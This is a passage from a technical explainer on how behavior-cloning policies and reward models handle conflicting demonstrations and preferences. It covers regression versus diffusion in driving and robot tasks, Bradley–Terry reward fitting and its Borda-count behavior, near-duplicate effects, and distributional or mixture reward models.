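In simulated driving, the planned route was drawn on the input, so the policy had little left to choose. Diffusion and the hybrid still completed every test drive, while regression completed 83% of the allotted time on average. Diffusion can therefore have an advantage even when the policy receives the missing variable, in this case the route.

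Machado and Antonelo then removed the planned route. The demonstrations now contained different turns at similar-looking intersections, so the usual explanation predicts that regression should do worst. In the training town, it did better than plain diffusion. The table shows average distance in the simulator's units:

| Policy | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 124.9 | 70.6 |
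| Diffusion | 51.9 | 165.7 |
| Hybrid | 304.7 | 384.0 |

The regression policy followed the same path on every run from a given checkpoint. The diffusion policy's path varied, but its runs often ended early and didn't consistently take distinct turns. The hybrid did better than both, which suggests that plain diffusion had trouble learning from the images and that being able to represent both turns wasn't enough to drive well.

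The numbers are very uncertain. Each method had two trained models in the first town and one in the second, and each model ran five times from the same starting point. The first-town figures also come from the best checkpoint for each method. Only the hybrid's lead was consistent, since regression and diffusion switched order between the towns.

### Evidence from large multi-task datasets

Large datasets could make conflicts more common, because more people record similar situations, or less common, because written instructions specify the task. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Datres and colleagues settle which effect is larger.

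The closest test is Pan and colleagues' comparison on LIBERO. On three of its task groups, the success rate of squared-error regression was within 5 percentage points of flow's. On the hardest, LIBERO-10, regression succeeded 78.0% of the time, flow 81.6% and MIP 82.2%. Regression with absolute error succeeded only 62.4% of the time. But the comparison started from π0, which had already been trained as a flow model on a large robot dataset, so it shows only that regression can work for the last stage of training. LIBERO's estimated number of modes was also among the lowest.

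Other large models differ in how they produce actions. *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites OpenVLA-OFT, which is trained to predict chunks of actions by minimizing absolute error, as evidence that regression works in such models. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters that still produces actions by flow matching, in four steps. Its developers may have chosen flow for the other benefits that Pan and colleagues identified, so the choice doesn't show that regression would have averaged modes.

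In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released a dataset of 3,553 hours of human-controlled robot work on 195 tasks. They also report that using fewer diffusion steps brought a policy's actions closer to the recorded ones on average, but didn't improve its performance on a real robot. Squared error would predict this effect, because fewer steps leave the output nearer the conditional mean. The result implies that the recorded actions vary around that mean, but it doesn't show that they form separate modes.

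Allshire and colleagues also had their robots carry part of the previous chunk over into the next one to prevent switching between modes. This suggests that switching was a practical concern, although they don't measure how often it would otherwise have happened.

The design of the network again made a large difference. Allshire and colleagues compared three ways of connecting a vision-language model to a diffusion model that produced the actions. The three versions averaged 11.7%, 32.6% and 61.4% progress across three real tasks. Because all three could represent several modes, that ability can't explain the differences.

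*MESA* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a diffusion policy trained on many tasks succeeded only 1.1% of the time on the paper's single-arm benchmark. On one task, putting a lime in a bowl, the same kind of policy did reasonably well with 1,000 demonstrations. With 100, success dropped sharply, and it fell to zero when training included other tasks. *MESA* suggests that the policy made poor use of the images and instructions. If a policy can't identify its task, representing every mode in the data only gives it more wrong actions to choose from.

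Researchers could use Allshire and colleagues' dataset to measure directly how often averaging limits robot policies. The dataset includes an anonymous identifier for each operator and, for 1,552 hours, labels for the steps within a task. Researchers could estimate the number of modes in the actions with and without this information, then train the same network with regression and with flow. If averaging limits large robot models, regression should perform worse than flow mainly where the recorded actions still conflict after the policy receives the images, the instruction and the current step.

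## What one reward model learns from people who disagree

Drivers who pass an obstacle on different sides usually share the goal of getting past it, but people who compare chatbot responses often want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators had judged the same pairs of responses. They counted a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

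Most of the disagreement came from taste or interpretation. Zhang and colleagues labeled samples of contested pairs by hand and found that response length contributed to disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while mistakes or broken output contributed in 14% and 24%. Some requests had two reasonable readings. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described such a server and the other began to act as one.

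### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Developers usually fit reward models with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each option a reward r, and the probability that a person chooses a over b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The probabilities depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change them.

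The loss for one comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Each comparison pushes the chosen option's reward up and the other's down, in proportion to 1 − P, so surprising choices have more effect. If a share p of people choose a over b, the pushes balance when the model's probability equals p, which gives

r(a) − r(b) = log(p / (1 − p))

A 75% majority therefore produces a reward difference of 1.10, and an even split produces 0. If everyone agrees, the difference grows without limit, so theorists usually add a small penalty on large rewards.

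The formula was designed for noisy judgments of a single underlying quality. A 75% majority for a leads to the same fitted rewards whether everyone leans toward a and picks it three times out of four, or three-quarters of people always pick a and the rest always pick b.

### Three ways to combine two people

Suppose two users disagree about how long responses should be. On a scale where 0 is medium, one user's ideal length is −1 and the other's is +1.

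A developer could average the ideal outcomes, which gives 0. This is what squared error does to steering angles.

A developer who knew how satisfied each user would be with each length could instead average the utilities. The best length then depends on how quickly satisfaction falls away from the ideal. If the utilities are −(x + 1)² and −(x − 1)², their average is −x² − 1, which peaks at 0. If each utility is a bell curve of height 1 and width s around the user's ideal, the average peaks at 0 only if s is at least 1. At s = 0.9, the best lengths are about −0.70 and +0.70. At s = 0.5, they are almost exactly the two ideals. With tastes this narrow, satisfying one user gives the best average. A short response gives one user a utility of 1 and the other almost nothing, for an average of 0.50, while a medium response gives each user 0.14.

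Reward modeling instead normally pools comparisons, which record only which of two responses each user preferred. Users who choose without error always pick the response whose length is closer to their ideal, whether their utilities are quadratic, wide or narrow. The three cases therefore produce the same data, although 0 is the best length in some and a poor one in others.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

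Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted rewards put options in the same order as their *Borda scores*. An option's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. (Their definition also counts each option as tying with itself, which changes the scores but not their order.) The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the 18th century.

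*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the learned rewards rank options in the same order as their actual win rates. At the end of training, the upward and downward pushes on each reward cancel, so each option's predicted win rate against the others equals its actual win rate. An option with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents, and therefore a higher actual win rate.

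The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any option any reward, and pairs that developers choose uniformly at random. Halpern and colleagues relax the last condition by allowing some options to appear more often than others, as long as both members of a pair are independent draws from the same distribution. Frequent opponents then count for more. If developers instead matched strong responses with strong ones and weak with weak, options would face different opponents and the theorem would no longer apply.

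Which options are available also matters. For the two users with ideal lengths of −1 and +1, the Borda score of a medium response depends on what else is in the comparisons:

| Other lengths compared | Score of 0 | Score of −1 and of +1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1.5 and +1.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| −2.5 and +2.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

Even if neither user's tastes change, adding slightly extreme lengths makes the users' two ideal lengths win. Adding very extreme ones makes the middle length win, because both users prefer a medium response to one that is far too long or far too short.

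Pooling averages percentiles rather than utilities. A person's percentile for an option is the share of options they like less than that one, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda score equals its average percentile across people. Someone's favorite gets the top percentile whether they love it or only slightly prefer it.

### What comparisons leave out

In the college-advice example from the first section, the chatbot can either mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, or leave it out. Suppose that reading about the grant lowers utility by 1 for the 80% of students it doesn't apply to and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. Mentioning it is then better on average, with a mean effect of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2. But only 20% of students prefer the response that mentions the grant, so that response's fitted reward, relative to leaving the grant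 out, is log(0.2/0.8) = log 0.25, or about −1.39. Later training would push the chatbot to stop mentioning the grant. The fitted reward would be the same if each low-income student gained 1,000 instead of 10.

People who choose less consistently when they care less reveal a little about how much they care. If each student chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, the 80% would pick the grant response 27% of the time, and the 20% would almost always pick it. It would win 41.5% of comparisons, giving a fitted reward of −0.34, which is closer to zero but still has the wrong sign. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that this kind of noise doesn't solve the problem in general. Even with two annotators, two options and unlimited comparisons, any method's estimate of the average reward can be wrong by an arbitrarily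 large amount.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the impossibility with two cases in which people choose without error. Option a is worth 0 to everyone. In the first case, option b is worth +3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, so it averages +1. In the second, b is worth +1 to half and −3 to the other half, so it averages −1. In both cases, half the population prefers a and half prefers b. Any method that uses only the comparisons must return the same rewards both times, so it gets at least one case wrong.

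Their positive result applies when people's departures from the average utility are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each option, with some weak conditions on the distribution's shape. The fitted rewards then rank options by average utility. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet the same-distribution condition because students disagree far more about one response than about the other.

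Agreement between the majority and the average doesn't guarantee the right ranking either. One of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples has three options:

- X is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest.
- Y is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, who are all among those who get nothing from X.
- Z is worth 2 to everyone.

X has the highest average utility (6, compared with 2.8 for Y and 2 for Z), and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But 90% prefer Y to Z, so Y's Borda score (0.65) is higher than X's (0.60), and the fitted reward is highest for Y.

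Developers often take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win. X would then come first. A majority vote makes matters worse in the Pell Grant example, because it turns an 80% preference into a unanimous one.

Collecting different data could help more than changing the voting rule. A single comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. According to results that Halpern and colleagues survey, asking each person for two comparisons can identify the mix of preference types in the population, under some conditions on the structure of preferences. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

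### When a compromise wins

Suppose two groups of equal size rank four responses. The first group's order is A, C, D, B, and the second's is B, C, D, A. The table gives two sets of average utilities. In both, people value their first choice at 10, their third at 1 and their last at 0, but they value their second choice at 2 in one set and at 9 in the other:

| Response | Borda score | Fitted reward | Average utility, second choice worth 2 | Average utility, second choice worth 9 |
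|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.53 | 2 | 9 |
| D | 0.33 | −0.53 | 1 | 1 |

C gets the highest reward although it is nobody's first choice, so the reward favors a compromise. People split evenly between C and A, and between C and B. C leads only because everyone prefers it to D, while half the people prefer D to A and the other half prefer D to B. Without D, the other three responses tie.

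Reinforcement learning magnifies C's modest lead. If the reference model produced all four responses equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would produce C about 99% of the time.

The comparisons don't contain enough information to tell whether that is bad. If people value their second choice at only 2, C gives them less than half the average utility of A or B. If they value it at 9, C is the best response by a wide margin and both groups get nearly what they wanted. Both cases produce the same rankings, and therefore the same reward model.

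Even at a value of 2, some people would defend C, because A and B each leave half the population with nothing. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broad acceptability over strong support, and note the standard criticism that this can give bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones. The dispute is partly ethical. (A later section discusses Harsanyi's theorem, an argument for adding up utilities.)

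Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. When second choices are worth 2, the first group gets only 2 from C. If its members claimed to prefer D to C, all four responses would tie, and a policy that picked one at random would give them 3.25 on average. But if both groups claimed to prefer D to C, D would win and everyone would get 1.

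Sometimes no single score can describe the group's preferences. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The fitted rewards are all equal, so the model predicts an even split for every pair, although the actual split is two to one. One alternative that Halpern and colleagues describe, *Nash learning from human feedback*, looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a majority of comparisons, without fitting a reward. In this example, that policy would produce each response a third of the time.

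They also report how much average utility the two approaches can lose. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with utilities between 0 and 1 multiplied by a number η, so that a larger η means more consistent choices. In the worst case, the ratio of the best policy's average utility to that of the policy with the highest fitted reward grows at least in proportion to η. With one comparison per person and a large η, Nash learning guarantees a ratio of about η/2, and no method can guarantee much less.

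### Confident scores for contested pairs

A Bradley–Terry model can represent an even split by giving two responses equal rewards. To find out whether real models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested each on about 500 new pairs. For each pair, they recorded the probability that the model gave to whichever response it scored higher. They trained one version on majority votes and another on every annotator's label:

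| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority votes | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority votes | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Agreed tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Contested | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Strongly contested | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The models were less confident about pairs that most annotators considered a tie, but they were about as confident on contested pairs as on pairs with an agreed winner. Training on majority votes hides the minority's labels, which should account for some of this confidence, but including every label lowered confidence on both kinds of pair without separating them. A small gap between two rewards didn't help identify contested pairs either. Used as a detector, it scored between 0.44 and 0.49, where guessing scores 0.5.

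The Borda theorem doesn't predict this failure. If annotators split evenly on a single pair and the model had unlimited data on it, it would give both responses the same reward. These models had to judge new responses from their text, and they had apparently learned which features tend to win without learning which features divide people. The test used one fairly small language model, so a larger one might do better, and fewer than 200 test pairs in each dataset were contested. The next section covers reward models that output a distribution of scores, which can represent disagreement directly.

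Language models used as judges behaved similarly. Given a standard judging prompt, they declared a winner in 74% of contested pairs on MultiPref and 73% of pairs with an agreed winner. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. Zhang and colleagues found that such judges can penalize a chatbot for asking what an ambiguous request means, even when people disagree about whether it should ask.

### Near-duplicates

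The Borda count depends on which options are compared, so adding copies of an existing option can change the winner. In the earlier example, Y leads X by 0.65 to 0.60. If we add two reworded versions of X that people like exactly as much, X ties with its copies and still wins 60% of its comparisons with Y and Z, so its score falls to 0.55. Y now loses 60% of the time to each of three options instead of one, and its score falls to 0.525. X now has the highest reward, although no one's preferences have changed.

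Near-duplicates are likely in practice because developers sample responses from language models, which tend to produce many versions of a few common answers. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fitting method isn't robust to near-duplicates, however similar the copies are. They demonstrate this using one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who placed different weights on food, art and romance. The reward model originally scored descriptions about romance highest, but it scored those about art highest after the researchers added near-duplicates.

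Their remedy weights each response by how unusual it is, measured as the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Near-duplicates divide one region between them, so together they count about as much as a single response. In the example with X, three copies would share the weight of one, and Y would regain its lead. In the Paris test, the weighted rewards barely changed when the researchers added duplicates.

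The remedy requires a numerical measure of how similar two responses are. If that measure rates a short refusal and a short answer as similar, the two will share weight even though people see them as opposites. Procaccia and colleagues built their Paris dataset to contain clear categories, and they say it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Where everyone agrees

Pooling preserves unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers a to b, then in each person's ranking a beats b and everything b beats, so a's Borda score must be higher than b's. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, use this to argue that a single reward model can learn a safety standard from people with conflicting goals.

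In this model, each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared part, and the shared part subtracts a penalty K for every unsafe action. Suppose a recorded run has L steps and the personal part is between −m and m at each step. The personal rewards of two runs can then differ by at most 2Lm. If K is larger than that, everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one, and the safe run also scores higher under the fitted reward. With 10 steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1 per step, K has to be more than 20. This is a strong assumption, because it means no personal benefit is worth a single unsafe action. If some people would accept a small risk to arrive sooner, the guarantee doesn't cover that choice.

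The same paper proves that a large enough group determines the entire ranking. The required share of the data is 1 − 1/n when the groups disagree about any of the n runs, or 90% for 10 runs and 99% for 100. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a smaller majority can dominate in practice. In two simulated tasks, Lin and Brown had the majority contribute ten times as much data as the others. The fitted reward scored safe runs above unsafe ones, as predicted, but it also gave too much reward to runs that suited the majority. Adding such a reward to a new task can therefore bring in the majority's goals along with the shared safety standard.

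The guarantee also fails if some annotators aren't judging safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on data in which half the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. The model trained on both kinds scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. The researchers had relabeled half of the data so that the prompt wouldn't reveal which criterion applied, as it often did with the original labels.

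A reward model that isn't flexible enough can fail to learn even a unanimous preference. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features and finds that the best fit can rank a response below one that everyone considers worse. This can happen even when every annotator has compared every pair.

As a simplified example, suppose 70% of annotators strongly prefer longer responses, 30% strongly prefer shorter ones, and everyone slightly prefers more accurate ones. The reward is w₁ × length + w₂ × accuracy. In one kind of pair, the first response is 1 unit longer and 1 unit less accurate than the second. In another, it is 2 units longer and equally accurate. Length decides every annotator's choice in both, so 70% choose the longer response each time. To match those votes, the model needs w₁ − w₂ = 0.85 and 2w₁ = 0.85, which gives w₁ =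 0.42 and w₂ = −0.42. The weight on accuracy is negative because the first kind of pair has half the length difference but the same split of votes, and the model can only fit that by rewarding lower accuracy. When two responses are equally long, it therefore gives the less accurate one a higher reward, even though every annotator would prefer the other.

Comparisons between equally long responses would correct this if they were common enough. If they were a twentieth as common as each of the other kinds, w₂ would still be −0.26. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, likewise propose choosing the comparison data carefully, so that developers can keep the usual training method. They apply the analysis to written principles, treating each principle as a voter. In that setting, a response could be less helpful and more toxic than another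 and still earn a higher reward. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) notes that such rewards can also contradict majority preferences, and studies what must be given up to rule out both failures.

Large reward models usually adjust their features during training, so they are more flexible than these proofs assume. The proofs don't show how often such models reverse a unanimous preference, which has to be measured empirically.

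### Rewards inferred from mixed demonstrators

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons. A common version assumes that people choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(reward). If the people have different goals, fitting one reward to all their demonstrations has the same problem as pooling comparisons.

In the steering example, the result depends on what shapes the reward can take. If it must be a downward parabola, the implied distribution of angles is a bell curve, so the best fit again sends the car into the obstacle. If the reward can take any shape, it has peaks near −1 and +1 and a deep valley between them. One reward can therefore preserve both modes when the drivers differ only in how they reach a shared goal. But suppose those who went left were heading for the airport and those who went right for the station. The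 same two-peaked reward would rate both turns highly, wherever the passenger wanted to go.

Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021), in *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*, report that existing methods usually encode only one behavior. Their method sums classifiers, trained one after another, into a reward that can cover several solutions. In simulated tasks, the resulting policies were as good as those from behavior cloning methods designed for varied demonstrations.

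Other researchers fit several rewards. One approach, by Babes and colleagues, which *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes, sorts demonstrations into groups by alternating between two steps:

1. Estimate how likely it is that each current reward produced each demonstration.
2. Refit each reward, giving more weight to the demonstrations it probably produced.

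This resembles how the curves in a mixture density network divide up the recordings. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) identifies assigning demonstrations to rewards as the main difficulty, especially when the number of rewards is unknown. It also notes that a single driver's style can differ before, during and after a merge. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) therefore assigns a reward to each step of a demonstration rather than to the whole demonstration.

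Fitting completely separate rewards ignores what the demonstrators have in common. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) cites research on airline pilots who flew the same prescribed flight plan so differently that the researchers found it more practical to learn from one recording and ignore the others. The paper's own method keeps all the recordings and learns one reward for the shared task plus another for each strategy. Lin and Brown divide the reward in a similar way when learning from comparisons, and acknowledge that the division isn't unique. Moving some reward from the shared part to every individual part leaves each person's total unchanged, so their behavior alone doesn't determine how much of the reward belongs to the shared goal and how much to personal style.

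## Reward models that represent disagreement

If a reward model gives each response a single score, a response that everyone finds mediocre can get the same score as one that half of people love and half dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore proposed *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each response a distribution of scores. The distribution should cover the scores that different people, or people applying different criteria, would give.

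### A distribution of scores for each response

The simpler version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The probability that response a beats response b is

P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the loss is −log of the probability of the recorded choice.

Nobody reports the spread, so the model has to infer it from how often a response beats different opponents. Suppose a response has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and its opponents have means of −1, 0 and +1 and very little spread. It wins about 69%, 50% and 31% of the time. If its spread were very small too, it would win almost always, half the time and almost never. A contested response is therefore one whose win rate changes little with the quality of its opponent. The model can't infer spread from a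 single pair, because an even split fits equal means with any σ.

The second version outputs a histogram, with a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. The probability that a beats b is the chance that a score drawn from a's histogram is higher than one drawn from b's, with ties counting as half. A histogram can represent disagreement with two peaks. A bell curve fitted to the same disagreement would center between them, although its large σ would still indicate that the response is contested.

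Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested both distributional models on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 are worth their own number to everyone. Any option a above 0.8 is worth 2a to half the population and nothing to the rest. Option 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average, more than any option below 0.8. But only half the population prefers it to those options, so a standard reward model ranks it level with option 0.4. The distributional models correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

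To summarize a whole dataset, the method calculates

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within responses)

This is the law of total variance again, with responses in place of modes. An r² of 1 means the responses account for all the variation in scores, and a lower value means something outside the model's input also affects the scores.

### Choosing by a low quantile

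The 2023 experiment used the previous section's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on both together. The histogram model's values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both models, the lower r² on the combined labels showed that mixing them had added hidden context, even though neither model received the criterion behind each label. The two models' values differ so much on the same data that an r² means little by itself. Careless labeling would also lower r².

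A developer can rank responses by a low quantile of their score distributions instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 0.01 quantile, the score that only 1% of the distribution falls below. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is μ − 2.33σ. A response with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 scores −1.33, below one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, which scores 0.03. This rule penalizes responses that are helpful but harmful, because their helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflict, which widens the score distribution.

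| Model trained on the combined labels | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Histogram | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Histogram, low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

On the 187 test pairs, the histogram model favored the harmful response 25 times when scored by its low quantile, compared with 47 times for the standard model. Without the low quantile, both distributional models made this error more often than the standard model did, so the benefit came from the cautious scoring that the distributions made possible. The researchers compared scores only and didn't train a chatbot on them.

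This kind of caution is better suited to safety than to matters of taste. In the Pell Grant example, if omitting the grant has a value of 0 for every student, the low quantile is −1 for mentioning it (the value to most students) and 0 for omitting it. The cautious rule would therefore omit it, as the standard reward model does.

### Several rewards instead of one

A spread shows that people disagree about a response but not which opinions go together. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, fit K reward functions at once. Each is a Bradley–Terry model, and the predicted probability for a prompt x is

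P(a over b) = Σ_k w_k(x) / (1 + exp(−(r_k(x, a) − r_k(x, b))))

A small network sets the weights w_k from the prompt, so one component can get most of the weight for jokes and another for technical questions. The loss is −log of this probability plus a term that discourages the network from relying on a single component. Three components can reproduce the cycle of majority preferences from the previous section, which a single reward can't.

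In a second stage, the network receives a note about what the user wants and learns new weights from 50 examples per criterion. For each example, the method multiplies each component's weight by exp(−loss/τ), where τ controls the size of the update, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With τ = 1, two equally weighted components that assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the recorded choice would get new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The network then learns to predict these weights from the prompt and the note.

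The tests used HelpSteer2 and RPR, a dataset with criteria such as clarity and humor:

| Method | Accuracy on HelpSteer2 | Accuracy on RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo | 78.3% | 82.2% |

Part of the gain comes from the notes, which the single reward didn't have. The gain on RPR shrank to about one percentage point when both models trained on a large general dataset instead. When the researchers picked the best component for each RPR criterion themselves, accuracy was 92.1%, so choosing the right component remains a large source of error.

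The disagreement in these tests was also partly artificial. Shen and colleagues turned ratings on several criteria into separate comparisons, pooled them, and dropped training pairs on which all the criteria agreed. The results show that a mixture can separate criteria that researchers have pooled, but not that it can find groups of people.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to people's comparisons of simulated robot movements. Its reward model has four "experts", and a network weights them according to the movement. A policy trained on the resulting reward scored an average of 84.3 on six locomotion tasks, compared with 77.4 for the same design with one expert. On five manipulation tasks, the success rates were 74.6% with four experts and 73.4% with one.

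MiCRo averages its experts' predicted probabilities, whereas PrefMoE averages its experts' rewards before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. PrefMoE therefore still gives each movement a single score and does not represent two people with opposite views of the same pair. It is better understood as a more flexible single reward.

Its advantage depended on the number of annotators. With the number of comparisons held fixed, four experts did no better than one when 10 people supplied the labels, but clearly better when 100 did. This suggests that extra capacity alone doesn't explain the gain. But the extra experts also helped with random errors. For each additional 10% of labels the researchers flipped, the four-expert model lost about 3.4 points, compared with 6.8 for the single-expert model. An improvement on conflicting labels is therefore weak evidence that the experts correspond to different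 values.

### Rewards for individual users and demonstrators

A latent variable z can represent a single user instead of a group. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes *variational preference learning*, which infers z from a few of a user's comparisons and gives it to the reward model along with the response. This resembles the conditional variational autoencoder for robot actions, except that z describes a person's taste instead of a route.

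A few comparisons can be enough to identify a user's type if the reward model has already learned what types exist. Suppose two equally common types favor opposite responses in each comparison, and users pick the response their type favors 88% of the time. After one choice, the model can assign 88% probability to one type, and after three consistent choices, more than 99%.

Shen and colleagues used 16 labeled examples per criterion from the test set to reweight MiCRo's components, which raised accuracy on RPR to 89.7%. The same procedure reached only 68.2% with an ensemble whose members had not specialized in the same way, so a few labels help most when the model has already separated the preferences.

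LEMUR uses more information because it records which teacher gave each label. It fits one reward model per teacher and trains six policies that weight the teachers differently, so each user can choose among them. On four simulated control tasks, policies trained on pooled labels or on the average of the learned rewards made little progress, while LEMUR came closest to policies trained on the teachers' true rewards. This comparison favors LEMUR, because its result for each teacher is the best of six policies, while each baseline had only one. Compared with a pooled-label method that also trained six policies, LEMUR offered a clearly better set of tradeoffs on one task and showed no clear difference on the other three.

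For demonstrations, the previous section's method fits a reward to each group of recordings, but a developer must choose the number of groups. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that lets the number grow. Before using a demonstration's content, the method assigns it a probability of joining each existing group in proportion to the group's size, and a probability of starting a new group in proportion to a constant α. With α = 1 and nine other demonstrations split six and three, these probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. The method then updates them according to how well each group's reward explains the recorded actions.

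In three simulated grid worlds, policies derived from the learned rewards were closer in value to the experts' policies than those from two earlier methods. One earlier method needed the number of groups in advance, and the other could learn only rewards that were weighted sums of given features. Fixing the number of groups at two or five made results worse when the true number was different. Results still depended on α, with larger values producing more groups and values between 0.5 and 1 working best. The simulated experts also followed their own rewards perfectly, which makes groups easier to find than they would be among people.

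### Whether a component is a value, a style or noise

A mixture of reward models can predict choices well even if none of its components matches any person's preferences. For example, a mixture of two equally weighted components predicts an even split on a pair whether the components give 90% and 10% or both give 50%. Other pairs narrow the possibilities only if something connects them, such as knowing which labels came from the same person. MiCRo's loss treats every comparison separately, so nothing ties a component to a group of people.

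Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove how little anonymous forced choices reveal. An even split could come from three very different populations:

- Everyone picks at random.
- Half of people always pick one response and half always pick the other.
- Nobody has a preference, but the form requires an answer.

No amount of such data can separate these cases. Two changes to the questions can. The first is to ask some people the same question twice and calculate

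persistent disagreement = 2 × (rate at which two people disagree − rate at which one person contradicts themselves)

With an even split, two people disagree 50% of the time. If people also contradict themselves 50% of the time, persistent disagreement is 0, and the split is noise. If they contradict themselves 10% of the time, persistent disagreement is 0.8. The second change is to offer a "no preference" option, which directly measures how many people would rather not choose.

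Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a rule. If many people decline to choose, the system should ask for more information or abstain. If few do, it should personalize when persistent disagreement is high and otherwise treat the disagreement as noise. They tested the rule only on synthetic data. The rule also assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given the person's underlying view. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make noise look like persistent disagreement.

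Even a lasting disagreement may be about style. Someone who always wants short answers is as consistent as someone with a firm moral conviction, and response length was a common source of disagreement in the datasets from the previous section. Saravanan and colleagues do not claim that every persistent disagreement reflects a difference in values. To find out what a component represents, a developer could change only the length of responses and see whether the component's preference changes.

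Recovering average utility takes repeated answers as well. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities. If p is the probability that a person picks a over b, the utility difference, in Bradley–Terry units, is

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ_k (p^k − (1 − p)^k) / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

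With d answers from the same person to the same question, a simple estimator recovers the first d terms on average. For a true difference of 1, one answer recovers 0.46, three recover 0.82 and five recover 0.93. The missing part shrinks so quickly that the number of repeats only needs to grow with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the ranking must detect. Fitting each person's utilities within fixed limits and averaging the results can require a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ², because the limits bias the estimates.

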